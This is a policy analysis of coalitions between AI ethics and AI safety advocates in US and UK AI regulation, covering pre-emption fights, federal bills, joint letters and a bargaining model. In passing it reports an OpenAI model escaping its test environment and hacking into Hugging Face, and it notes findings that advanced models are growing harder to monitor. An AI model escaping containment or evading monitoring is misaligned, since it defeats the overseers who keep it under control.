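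In 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognised framework for AI auditing, including independent organisations that verify AI systems. Connecticut and Virginia have similar frameworks, according to WilmerHale. An auditor could in principle test a hiring tool for discrimination or a frontier model for its ability to evade control, so the framework could be useful to both AI ethics and AI safety advocates. But SB 53 still does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor, and AB 1018 had dropped its audit requirement before it stalled.

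## What has united the two groups in US national politics?

Present-harms and loss-of-control advocates have mainly united against pre-emption, meaning attempts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Organisations from both groups signed the same letters opposing these attempts, but they mostly wrote separately when proposing federal rules of their own.

### The ten-year freeze

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to the year's main budget bill that would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing almost any law on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The clause covered both laws on frontier AI and laws on automated decisions, so neither group could save the laws it supported by giving up the other's.

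About 140 organisations signed *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to Congress published by the progressive campaign group Demand Progress. The signatories included the Leadership Conference and DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, also signed, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns on both children's safety and advanced AI. This was a real change from the quarrel over the pause letter two years earlier. The signatories expected to disagree about other parts of the budget bill, but wrote that "when it comes to this provision, we are united".

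The signatories could agree partly because of how they described the danger. They began with hiring, housing, health care and policing, and later mentioned cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological weapons, both of which are threats from people who might use AI. They did not mention AI escaping human control, so DAIR could sign without accepting the idea it had spent 2023 attacking.

In the version for the Senate, dated 25 June, Demand Progress and its allies added that no form of the freeze would be acceptable. This mattered when a compromise appeared a few days later.

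Other coalitions overlapped with this one. The Leadership Conference organised a letter from 60 groups, including the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union, but no AI safety organisation signed it. The Leadership Conference's arguments were almost entirely about discrimination. For example, it warned that the freeze could block state laws requiring accuracy tests for face recognition, and said that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by such systems were Black. Encode and three children's and youth organisations led another letter, from 77 groups, according to Common Sense Media (2025).

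ARI seems to have organised the widest range of people. In MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, ARI says it helped assemble more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators, collected over 25,000 petitions and held a press conference with Republican state lawmakers. Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* also counts more than 130 advocacy groups among the opponents, probably the same ones. On 30 June the Future of Life Institute, a leading organisation concerned with humans losing control of AI, signed a letter against the compromise alongside the NAACP and the research institute Data & Society. This letter is the best evidence that the alliance reached an organisation of that kind.

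### Who defeated it

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Fewer senators objected to the freeze than the vote suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the Republican who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it once it had no chance of passing.

The outcome depended on Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the freeze. Over the last weekend she agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions meant to protect children and artists. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that she withdrew her support after advocacy groups pointed to a loophole that they said would make Tennessee lose its own laws on both. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* quotes Cruz as saying the compromise could have "passed easily" with her support. He had an obvious reason to think so, but the claim is plausible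 because Democrats and their allies held 47 of the 100 seats and needed at least four Republicans to remove the clause.

Much of the pressure on Republicans came from other Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 attorneys general from both parties and the conservative Heritage Foundation had objected to the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The Verge reported that on the final day, when most people thought the compromise had settled the matter, the conservative lawyer Mike Davis took over an hour of Steve Bannon's *War Room* show to campaign against it. Someone quoted in Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* called Republican hostility to Big Tech "the differentiating factor".

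Advocates on the left could not have supplied those votes. The Leadership Conference said in *Leadership Conference Urges Senators to Vote “YES” on Cantwell-Blackburn Amendment 2814* that it would score senators on the amendment, but few Republicans from conservative states would fear a poor score from a civil rights coalition. Advocates probably did more by keeping the clause in the news, warning that states might lose broadband money, and finding the loophole. ARI's contribution is harder to separate from that of the Republican dissenters because it had recruited some of them.

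The last argument was about children, country musicians' voices and the power of technology companies. It had little to do with discrimination or loss of control, the two groups' main concerns. The vote is therefore good evidence that the groups can work together against a common threat, but weaker evidence that their unity decides the result.

### From a freeze to a floor

Supporters of pre-emption tried and failed again that December to pass it through the annual defence bill. President Trump then bypassed Congress with an executive order on 11 December. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a statement that federal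 rules could override a law like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these steps.

The case for one national rulebook is partly about cost. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Its chief economist estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. Industry groups also warn that start-ups cannot cope with fifty sets of rules and that China would benefit.

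The argument is reasonable for developers, because they usually train one model for the whole country and cannot easily train a different one for each state. It is much weaker for employers, insurers and landlords, who already follow different state laws on dismissal, insurance and rent. A national rulebook for frontier models would therefore be easier to justify than a ban on state laws about automated decisions.

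EPIC's reply is more about legal power than cost. Its director, Alan Butler, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and EPIC made the same argument to the FTC about its proposed statement. Butler's argument is strong against an executive order but would not work against a statute, because Congress can pre-empt state law. It also does not answer the complaint about fifty sets of rules.

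Lack of authority may also matter less than EPIC would like. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder, notice-based law, which EPIC said removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not be the main reason for the change, since Colorado's legislators had already been uneasy enough to postpone the original law. Civil rights groups had responded to the executive order with a more political argument. Maya Wiley, who heads the Leadership Conference, said they could never support a ban on local protections while there were no federal ones, according to the Lawyers' Committee's *Leading civil rights organizations respond to executive order*.

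The most serious proposal in Congress came from both parties. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have suspended state laws on AI *development* for three years but left states free to regulate how organisations *deploy* AI.

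More than 130 organisations rejected the draft in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The AI Now Institute and Data & Society signed alongside the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group. The organisations argued that the distinction between development and deployment would not hold, because a developer can prevent dangerous behaviour only by changing how it trains the model. They gave the examples of a model that helps someone build a bioweapon and an algorithm that denies loans based on race.

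The bioweapon example is more convincing than the loan example, because a state can forbid a bank to use a discriminatory algorithm, and the bank can comply by testing it and choosing another, without training a model. The signatories argued more convincingly that a company could claim almost any state law regulates development, and that an attorney general with a small budget might give up before a court decided. Colorado's retreat makes this worry more plausible.

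The draft also gave the safety side more reason to accept pre-emption than the 2025 freeze had. The Alliance's chief executive praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the pre-emption, according to ArcaMax. ARI ran advertisements against pre-emption in Trahan's home state.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, the figure California had used in SB 1047. States could not impose new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reports. States would keep their general laws, their rules for organisations that use AI, and their protections for children. The bill also includes system-level oversight. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a cabinet secretary could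 restrict a frontier model to prevent an imminent catastrophe, and a developer that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. California's SB 53 gives state officials no such power.

The narrower bill divided the draft's critics. Encode's general counsel called it "meaningfully better" than the draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, later endorsed the bill. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledged some improvements but still objected to the pre-emption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

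The disagreement reflects what each group stands to lose. A total freeze on state AI laws threatens both groups, but the FRONTIER Act would restrict only future state laws on frontier developers and leave laws on hiring or housing mostly alone. Present-harms groups therefore have less to lose from it. Loss-of-control groups would give up some freedom to seek state laws in return for a federal law on their main concern, and some may think that worthwhile. The two groups have less reason to fight pre-emption together when Congress targets it more precisely.

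On 19 November Trahan released an outline that changes the clause again, to "floor pre-emption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. She has not yet published the full text.

### What each group asked Congress for

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate about a federal framework for AI, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the research organisation FAR.AI, as well as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, two democracy groups (Common Cause and Issue One) and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

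All of them endorsed the claim that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Similar language had started the quarrel of 2023, but here consumer and democracy groups supported it. They cited recent events as the reason, including whistleblower reports and a summer of incidents with AI agents.

The signatories wanted the government to set binding safety standards for advanced AI, independent evaluators to audit the models, and states to remain free to go further. Officials and auditors would supervise the developers, which is system-level oversight. The signatories made no request about discrimination, the review of individual decisions, or a shutdown duty.

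The signatories may have had an innocent reason for leaving out discrimination, since they described the three requests as a foundation for dealing with frontier risks and accepted that other measures also deserved attention. But their examples of those measures were whistleblower protection and safety rules for children's chatbots. They did not mention discrimination there either, and no major civil rights organisation signed.

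Two months earlier, civil rights groups had sent the House their own agenda, which included bias tests and a right to sue. The 30 signatories of The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026) include ARI and the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, but no organisation that works mainly on loss of control.

| Letter | Organisations | Civil rights and AI ethics signatories, for example | Signatories that campaign on advanced AI, for example | Main request |
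|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand Progress, May–June 2025** | About 140 | Leadership Conference, DAIR | Encode, ARI | No freeze on state laws |
| **Leadership Conference, June 2025** | 60 | NAACP, Color of Change | None | No freeze on state laws |
| **Demand Progress, June 2026** | More than 130 | AI Now Institute, Data & Society | Alliance for Secure AI | Reject the Great American AI Act |
| **Leadership Conference, July 2026** | 30 | National Urban League, Data & Society | ARI | Bias tests, a right to sue, no pre-emption |
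| **Senate letter, September 2026** | 20 | None | Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Binding standards, independent evaluation, no weakening of state law |

Only ARI, Public Citizen and Demand Progress's political arm signed both of the last two letters. Public Citizen signed all five, so a consumer group has done nationally what unions did in California. Even so, both sets of signatories want compulsory independent audits, one to find discrimination and the other to find dangerous capabilities, and both want to keep state law.

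At least one national coalition has asked for both kinds of oversight. In July 2025, soon after the Senate vote, Encode and several children's organisations led another letter against reviving the freeze. They asked for testing before and after release, and for guaranteed access to human review when AI makes an important decision about someone's schooling, health care or job. The AI Now Institute and the Latino civil rights organisation UnidosUS signed. The two requests were part of a long list, and adding a request to a list takes little commitment. But the letter shows that an organisation active on frontier AI was willing to lead a public call for decision-level oversight.

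Civil rights groups have also begun to use AI safety advocates' evidence. On 14 September 2026, two days before the Senate letter, nine civil rights, housing and consumer organisations wrote to Senate leaders about a financial bill that would let firms test AI on real customers while exempt from some laws. Most of the letter concerned racial discrimination in lending, but it also described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment in July and hacked into Hugging Face. The signatories concluded that nobody can currently test AI safely where regulations are suspended. They included the Leadership Conference, as well as Common Cause, which also signed the letter two days later.

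The comparison is a little loose, because a legal exemption for a mortgage lender is different from a sealed computer in a laboratory, and a lending model can discriminate without escaping human control. Still, these groups found a way to use loss-of-control incidents without dropping their own subject.

The two groups' priorities have stayed distinct. *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the Leadership Conference's technology centre that same month, covers hiring, disability, data centres, immigration surveillance, Latino civil rights, state law and voting.

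### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Safety advocates made the most ambitious attempt at a joint programme. The Future of Life Institute organised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose clauses on control and shutdown show what advocates worried about losing control of AI want from an overseer. Unions, churches and progressive groups helped draft it, and after several drafting workshops about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel on 26–28 January 2026 to ratify it. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, sent the invitations and that the guests did not know who else was coming until they entered the room.

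The organisers invited nobody from the AI industry because the institute feared that company representatives would dominate the discussion. Supporters of the institute's 2017 principles had included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has since signed the new document.

The declaration's support for human oversight is strong but unspecific. Its signatories want people to choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and to have the authority to override those systems. An advocate focused on present harms could read this as covering a decision to refuse someone a benefit. But no clause gives the person affected a right to a reason, a hearing or an appeal. The closest clause requires AI used in medicine, law, finance or therapy to meet the professional duties of those fields, including informed consent, which would help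 a patient more than a tenant. The principles also do not mention discrimination.

It is hard to say which present-harms organisations stayed away. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's announcement, lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen, the Congress of Christian Leaders and others, but no major civil rights organisation. Others may be among the 313 organisations that the institute says have now signed. One individual on the list, Meredith Whittaker, co-founded the AI Now Institute and is a prominent critic of the industry. The guest list for New Orleans is private, so civil rights groups may have declined an invitation or never received one. Any that declined don't seem to have published their reasons.

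The closest thing to a public reservation came from a supporter, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which endorsed the "spirit" of the principles but attached its own statement. In that statement, the institute opposed discriminatory uses of AI, objected to treating the adoption of AI as inevitable, and asked for protection of workers' civil rights, which the principles had left out.

The public would probably have accepted a clause on discrimination. In a poll for the Leadership Conference, 75 percent supported requiring companies to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate, and support was strong in both parties. The least popular ideas in the institute's own poll of the declaration had 69 percent support, though the comparison is rough because the two polls used different questions.

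Politicians and activists may have been divided over rules on AI bias. After losing the 2025 vote, Cruz blamed, among others, "radical left-wing groups" that wanted state rules to "mandate woke AI". To a Republican who sees bias rules that way, a declaration with a clause on discrimination would look like a Democratic programme. At least 94 percent of those in New Orleans approved each position in the declaration. Such wide agreement among such different people suggests that the drafters had avoided the subjects most likely to divide them, though the institute may also have invited people who already agreed.

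### Bannon, the unions and the churches

This breadth gives the coalition more influence over legislators. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers and helped to draft the declaration, told Nguyen that her union could exert only so much pressure alone, but that adding other unions, religious organisations and allies from the other party would make legislators nervous. The 2025 vote supports her view. Bannon, who signed the declaration, reached Republican senators' own voters on the day it mattered, which no civil rights or AI safety organisation could have done.

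Churches and unions also bring their members. They have their own reasons for wanting people in charge, such as the dignity of work or the care of children. Some of these reasons resemble the worries behind gradual disempowerment more than fears of a rogue AI.

In March 2026 a new group, Humans First, held a meeting for Trump supporters and opponents in a New York church hall. Joe Allen, who had been in New Orleans, spoke for the right, and one of the organisers came from the climate movement. A month later the group relaunched as "grassroots conservatives" fighting for an "America First AI policy", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. This is a discouraging start for alliances between left and right, though one small group's change of direction doesn't prove that they fail.

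Some of the disagreements are about policy. Humans First campaigned for a Florida bill that would require a parent's consent before children could open accounts with chatbot companions. Its opponents included people who object to age checks and digital identity cards, Spitfire News reported. Privacy groups often share that objection. Civil rights organisations campaign against the use of AI to track immigrants, and they might hesitate to appear beside Bannon, a former Trump strategist who supports mass deportation. This is a guess, since no one has publicly given it as a reason for not signing.

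The two groups also disagree about priorities. A member of the institute's staff reported that people at the meeting kept saying they would not have "the luxury of debating all of those other issues" unless they got AI right. Many present-harms advocates would object, because for someone who has lost a flat or a job to a biased system, getting AI right means addressing those "other issues".

A second body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, has grown out of similar circles. It describes itself as more than 50 organisations on four continents working for AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair". Its founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, whose Project Liberty campaigns for people to control their own data. One of its five programmes is meant to coordinate policy in the states, in Washington and abroad. Because ARI is a member of the coalition, this programme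 could become a place to negotiate over both kinds of oversight, but none of the five is specifically about discrimination or individual decisions.

### After the November election

Democrats won the House of Representatives in November 2026 and take control in January. Another freeze like that of 2025 now looks unlikely, which helps both groups but removes much of what brought them together. The remaining threats come from the Justice Department's task force and the FTC, and legal work will matter more than letters in countering them. The lawsuits first targeted a law on automated decisions, so present-harms groups may have to do most of the defending.

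They also gain the most access. In July, the Leadership Conference sent its agenda to a commission of House Democrats, whose party will now run the House committees. Hearings on bias tests and a right to sue are quite likely, and the House might pass a bill. But President Trump would have to sign it, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto. According to the Leadership Conference, his administration is trying to eliminate disparate impact liability, which is central to what civil rights groups want.

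Loss-of-control advocates already have a bill with a Republican co-author, and some have begun to threaten politicians. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October Guardrails Action, which had signed the June letter against pre-emption, warned candidates of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation. A frontier law therefore seems more likely than a civil rights law before the next presidential election, though industry may oppose it more strongly now that it would no longer get a single rulebook in return.

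Democrats could pass the frontier bill with Republican help and leave discrimination legislation for another year. Civil rights groups could ask them to hold out for both, at the risk of getting neither. Loss-of-control groups will have to decide whether to support that demand when it might stop their own bill from passing. They never faced this choice while they were only opposing pre-emption.

Trahan's floor gives the two groups a specific issue to work on together. Someone will have to decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. If a federal agency decides, the present administration could rule that a strict state law merely adds paperwork. Both groups would be safer if the bill required courts to presume that a stricter state law remains in force. They have until Trahan publishes the text to ask for this.

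## Does a shared agenda weaken either concern?

Advocates may distrust a shared agenda for three reasons. They may think that talk of one danger makes the public care less about the other, that jointly written texts leave out one group's demands, or that legislators will give one group what it wants and ignore the other. Researchers have run experiments only on the claim about the public, and the results give it little support.

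### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about immediate dangers such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

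The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower the ratings for immediate harms. Those ratings rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, although the third experiment repeated this only weakly. Even after reading about extinction, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

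One result, however, suggested that extinction headlines might distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third and largest experiment partly to see whether the earlier results would hold. In that experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher among people who had read the extinction headlines, a difference that could easily be chance. Their figures imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but one as large as in the second experiment looks unlikely. The samples differed, though, since half the participants in the second experiment were British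 and all those in the third were American.

A survey suggests that the two concerns may even reinforce each other, though with only 82 respondents this may be noise. Those who first answered questions about AI safety then expressed more support for policies against AI bias, while the opposite order had no clear effect. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a reply from the safety side, recommends assuming in general that claims of distraction are false. It also notes that Hoes announced the result with a dismissive phrase about "sci-fi doom", so any bias of hers would have worked against the finding.

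Participants in these experiments could worry more about every risk at once, but a legislature's time is limited. A committee that spends its spring on a frontier AI bill has less time for hiring software, and a foundation cannot give the same money to a safety laboratory and a tenants' group. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, accepts that the experiments count against the idea that long-term risks simply distract individuals from present ones. It leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes herself is more careful than the title of her paper. She says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Finding out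 whether it does so in parliaments and foundations would require counting hearings, grants and regulators' staff over several years.

Loss-of-control advocates may have a different problem, which is that few members of the public act on warnings of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and do not see how the warnings relate to them. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. This gives loss-of-control advocates a self-interested reason to talk about present harms, but it is less reassuring for civil rights groups because discrimination is not among those examples. A coalition that chose its message this way could talk about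 present harms without mentioning bias.

### What joint texts leave out

Several joint texts can show whether one group's demands tend to disappear. In March 2026 The Elders, a group of former presidents and prime ministers, published *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed it, and so did Kate Crawford, whom Hoes and Gilardi cite for a 2016 warning that misguided fears about AI could divert resources. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, is addressed to the British prime minister and comes from ten organisations that work on rights and technology policy. No AI safety organisation signed it, so it serves here mainly as a comparison.

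| Text | Who joined | Discrimination | Review of decisions | Loss of control | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand Progress, June 2025** | Civil rights groups, DAIR, Encode, ARI | Yes | Only "recourse" | No | No |
| **EDRi, July 2025** | Digital-rights groups, The Future Society | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Future of Life Institute, January 2026** | AI safety advocates, unions, churches | No | Only a general power to override AI | Yes | Yes |
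| **The Elders, March 2026** | Former leaders, Bengio, Russell, Crawford | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Open Rights Group, December 2026** | Rights and technology-policy groups only | Yes | Only "effective remedy" | No | No |

None of these texts covers both discrimination and loss of control. Most probably reflect their organisers' concerns, since rights and consumer campaigners wrote about discrimination and the Future of Life Institute wrote about control. The Elders' declaration is more surprising because Bengio, who has argued publicly that AI could pose an existential risk, signed it although it does not warn of AI that people cannot control. It covers weapons, surveillance, discrimination and data centres' water use, and warns of catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks. It also asks for a broader idea of AI safety that includes "social, political, and economic impact", which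 many present-harms advocates have wanted for years.

If a joint text omits a word, that does not prove that anyone gave up a demand. People who write to oppose a delay don't need to list every danger, and outsiders don't know what the earlier drafts contained. A joint text can also include both kinds of oversight, as the July 2025 letter led by Encode did.

A fairer test is to compare two letters from June 2025, both opposing the ten-year freeze on state laws. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025) and its allies named groups at risk, including Black communities, Latino renters and people with disabilities. The wider coalition, in a letter published by Demand Progress, also objected to "algorithmic discrimination" but did not mention race or disability. Its examples were mostly sexualised chatbots, biased health-care decisions and deepfakes of women and girls.

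The joint letter therefore included the civil rights groups' demand but not its details. This did the groups little harm, because the signatories were only asking for a clause to be deleted, and the groups had already made their own case separately. Leaving such details out of a bill could do much more harm, since a discrimination law consists mostly of details such as who may sue and over what.

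Review of individual decisions gets the least support in the five texts. They come closest when they mention "recourse" or an "effective remedy", which could equally mean a human reviewer, a complaint form or a lawsuit. Both groups say they want a human with real authority, but when they write together they tend to leave out the official who could reverse a refusal.

The British letter shows what present-harms groups ask for without AI safety partners. The signatories want duties on everyone involved in making and using AI, bans on uses incompatible with human rights, and an independent regulator with real power. They also want Britain to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and to allow no exemptions that weaken protection. They rely on the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a parliamentary report published in September. The government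 missed the 14 November deadline for responding to it. A strong regulator could also supervise frontier developers, but the signatories do not ask for that.

Another group of British legislators did address both concerns in one report. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) is mainly about the safety of frontier AI, but it has a separate chapter on digital rights. It lists ten gaps in the country's rules, including the lack of a "power to stop" and weak liability and redress. The committee published it on 18 November, a day after the date on the rights groups' letter, so the groups could not have cited it.

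### From "Safety" to "Security"

A government can also narrow the agenda by itself. When Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, its stated goal was to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms, according to eWeek. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

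Kyle maintained that the work would not change. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on solutions to discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance.

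Advocates focused on present harms were not convinced. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* called the change a "significant narrowing of focus" and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had dropped. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected to the new partnership with defence scientists, partly because frontier models themselves have security weaknesses.

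Loss-of-control advocates did better. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse AI, and the institute has since published findings on how hard advanced models are becoming to monitor. The government chose threats that police and security agencies deal with, rather than simply choosing future dangers over present ones. The institute kept fraud and child abuse images, which are both happening now. The government dropped discrimination, where the organisation at fault may be a bank, an employer or the government itself.

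None of these documents suggests that loss-of-control groups asked for the change. It is also unclear how much present-harms groups lost. If Kyle was right about the institute's priorities, it had never done much about bias, so these groups mostly lost promised work rather than existing work. The promise still mattered because nobody else clearly took over that work. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights credited the government with important steps against some risks, "especially around national security". But it found that the law protecting people's rights from AI was patchy and confused, and that no single body coordinated regulation. Britain is therefore a fairly good example of a government that did more about one concern than the other, though a shared agenda was not obviously the cause.

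### When a legislator offers one group a deal

An invented example can help examine the fear that legislators will satisfy only one side. A bill has two clauses. The ethics advocates' clause gives people a human review of refused benefit claims, and the safety advocates' clause lets a regulator shut down dangerous models. Each group values its own clause at 10 points and the other's at *v* points. The joint bill passes with probability *p*, so its expected value to each group is *p*(10 + *v*).

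A legislator now offers one of the groups a bill that contains only its own clause and passes with probability *q*. That offer is worth 10*q*. The group does better by staying in the alliance as long as

*p*(10 + *v*) > 10*q*, or equivalently *q* < *p*(1 + *v*/10).

If *p* is 0.3 and *v* is 2, the joint bill is worth 3.6 points, and any offer with more than a 36 percent chance of passing breaks the alliance. The table shows this threshold for other values of *p* and *v*.

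| | *v* = 0 | *v* = 2 | *v* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint bill passes with *p* = 0.3** | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| **Joint bill passes with *p* = 0.4** | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Suppose the offer has a 40 percent chance of passing. The group that accepts it goes from 3.6 points to 4. The other group falls from 3.6 points to 0.8, because it now has only a 40 percent chance of a clause it values at 2. Together they lose 2.4 points. With these values of *p* and *v*, any offer with a chance between 36 and 60 percent benefits the group that accepts it but leaves the two groups worse off in total. A legislator who wants to pass as little as possible has a good reason to make such an offer.

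Loss-of-control advocates would raise their *v* if they took gradual disempowerment seriously, and present-harms advocates might raise theirs after incidents like the Medicare breach. Allies with votes or members, such as the unions in California, raise *p*. In the example, when *v* is 2, an ally who raises *p* from 0.3 to 0.4 moves the breaking point by 12 percentage points. When *p* is 0.3, persuading a group to care more about its partner's clause, so that *v* rises from 2 to 5, moves it by 9 points, though persuasion may be easier than recruiting an ally.

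Adding a clause can also change *p*, but not always for the worse. Most of the big companies still signed the EU's Code of Practice after its drafters strengthened its treatment of fundamental rights.

The model leaves out a lot. Nobody knows *p* or *q* to within six percentage points, and a legislator who offers a deal has a reason to exaggerate its chances. Real bargaining also weakens clauses more often than it deletes them, as happened when SB 53 lost its audits. The groups will also need each other again. One that takes a deal this year may later want its former partner's help to fight a repeal of its law, and the partner may be unwilling to give it.

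The value of *v* can be negative. A present-harms advocate may believe that a frontier law would lead legislators to consider AI dealt with, or a one-sided bill may pre-empt state laws that the other group relies on. If *v* is minus 2, the breaking point falls to 24 percent, which is lower than the joint bill's chance of passing. The group would then rather act alone with worse odds than help its supposed partner. The pre-emption clause in the FRONTIER Act therefore matters more to the alliance than the bill's failure to address discrimination, because present-harms groups can more easily accept a law that ignores them than one that removes their protections.

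### Company leaders as allies

Many present-harms advocates worry less about losing a clause than about allying themselves with executives who warn about the dangers of AI while selling it. A civil rights organisation that joins these executives in calling for regulation gives them credibility, and the resulting law may mostly require what their companies already do.

The British renaming gives this worry some support. The government used the same press release to drop bias from the institute's work and to announce a partnership with Anthropic. The release quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how the company's model Claude could help government agencies serve the public. There is no evidence that Anthropic wanted the institute to ignore bias, but an advocate could reasonably notice that the government partnered with a developer on the same day it took discrimination out of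 the institute's work.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, disputes one version of the complaint, which holds that talk of extinction creates hype and investment that distract people from current harms. It argues that a simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT impressed people, and that the faster development that followed made more of them worry about extinction. It also notes that companies care a good deal about immediate harms when those harms threaten their brands. But it grants that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from current harms.

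That last point is about executives, and a coalition can exclude them, as the Future of Life Institute did when it drafted its declaration. The signatories of The Elders' declaration rejected outright the idea that companies will regulate themselves. When a company supports a bill, present-harms advocates could also ask what the bill would require the company to do that it does not do now. If it would require very little, they have a good reason not to support the bill, whoever else has signed on.

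### Broader bills, more opponents

Loss-of-control advocates worry that a broad bill will attract the opponents of every measure in it. California's SB 947 had far more opponents than SB 53. A bill combining the two would have drawn opposition from school administrators, hospitals and ride-hailing companies as well as AI developers, and most of these groups don't object to a safety plan for frontier models.

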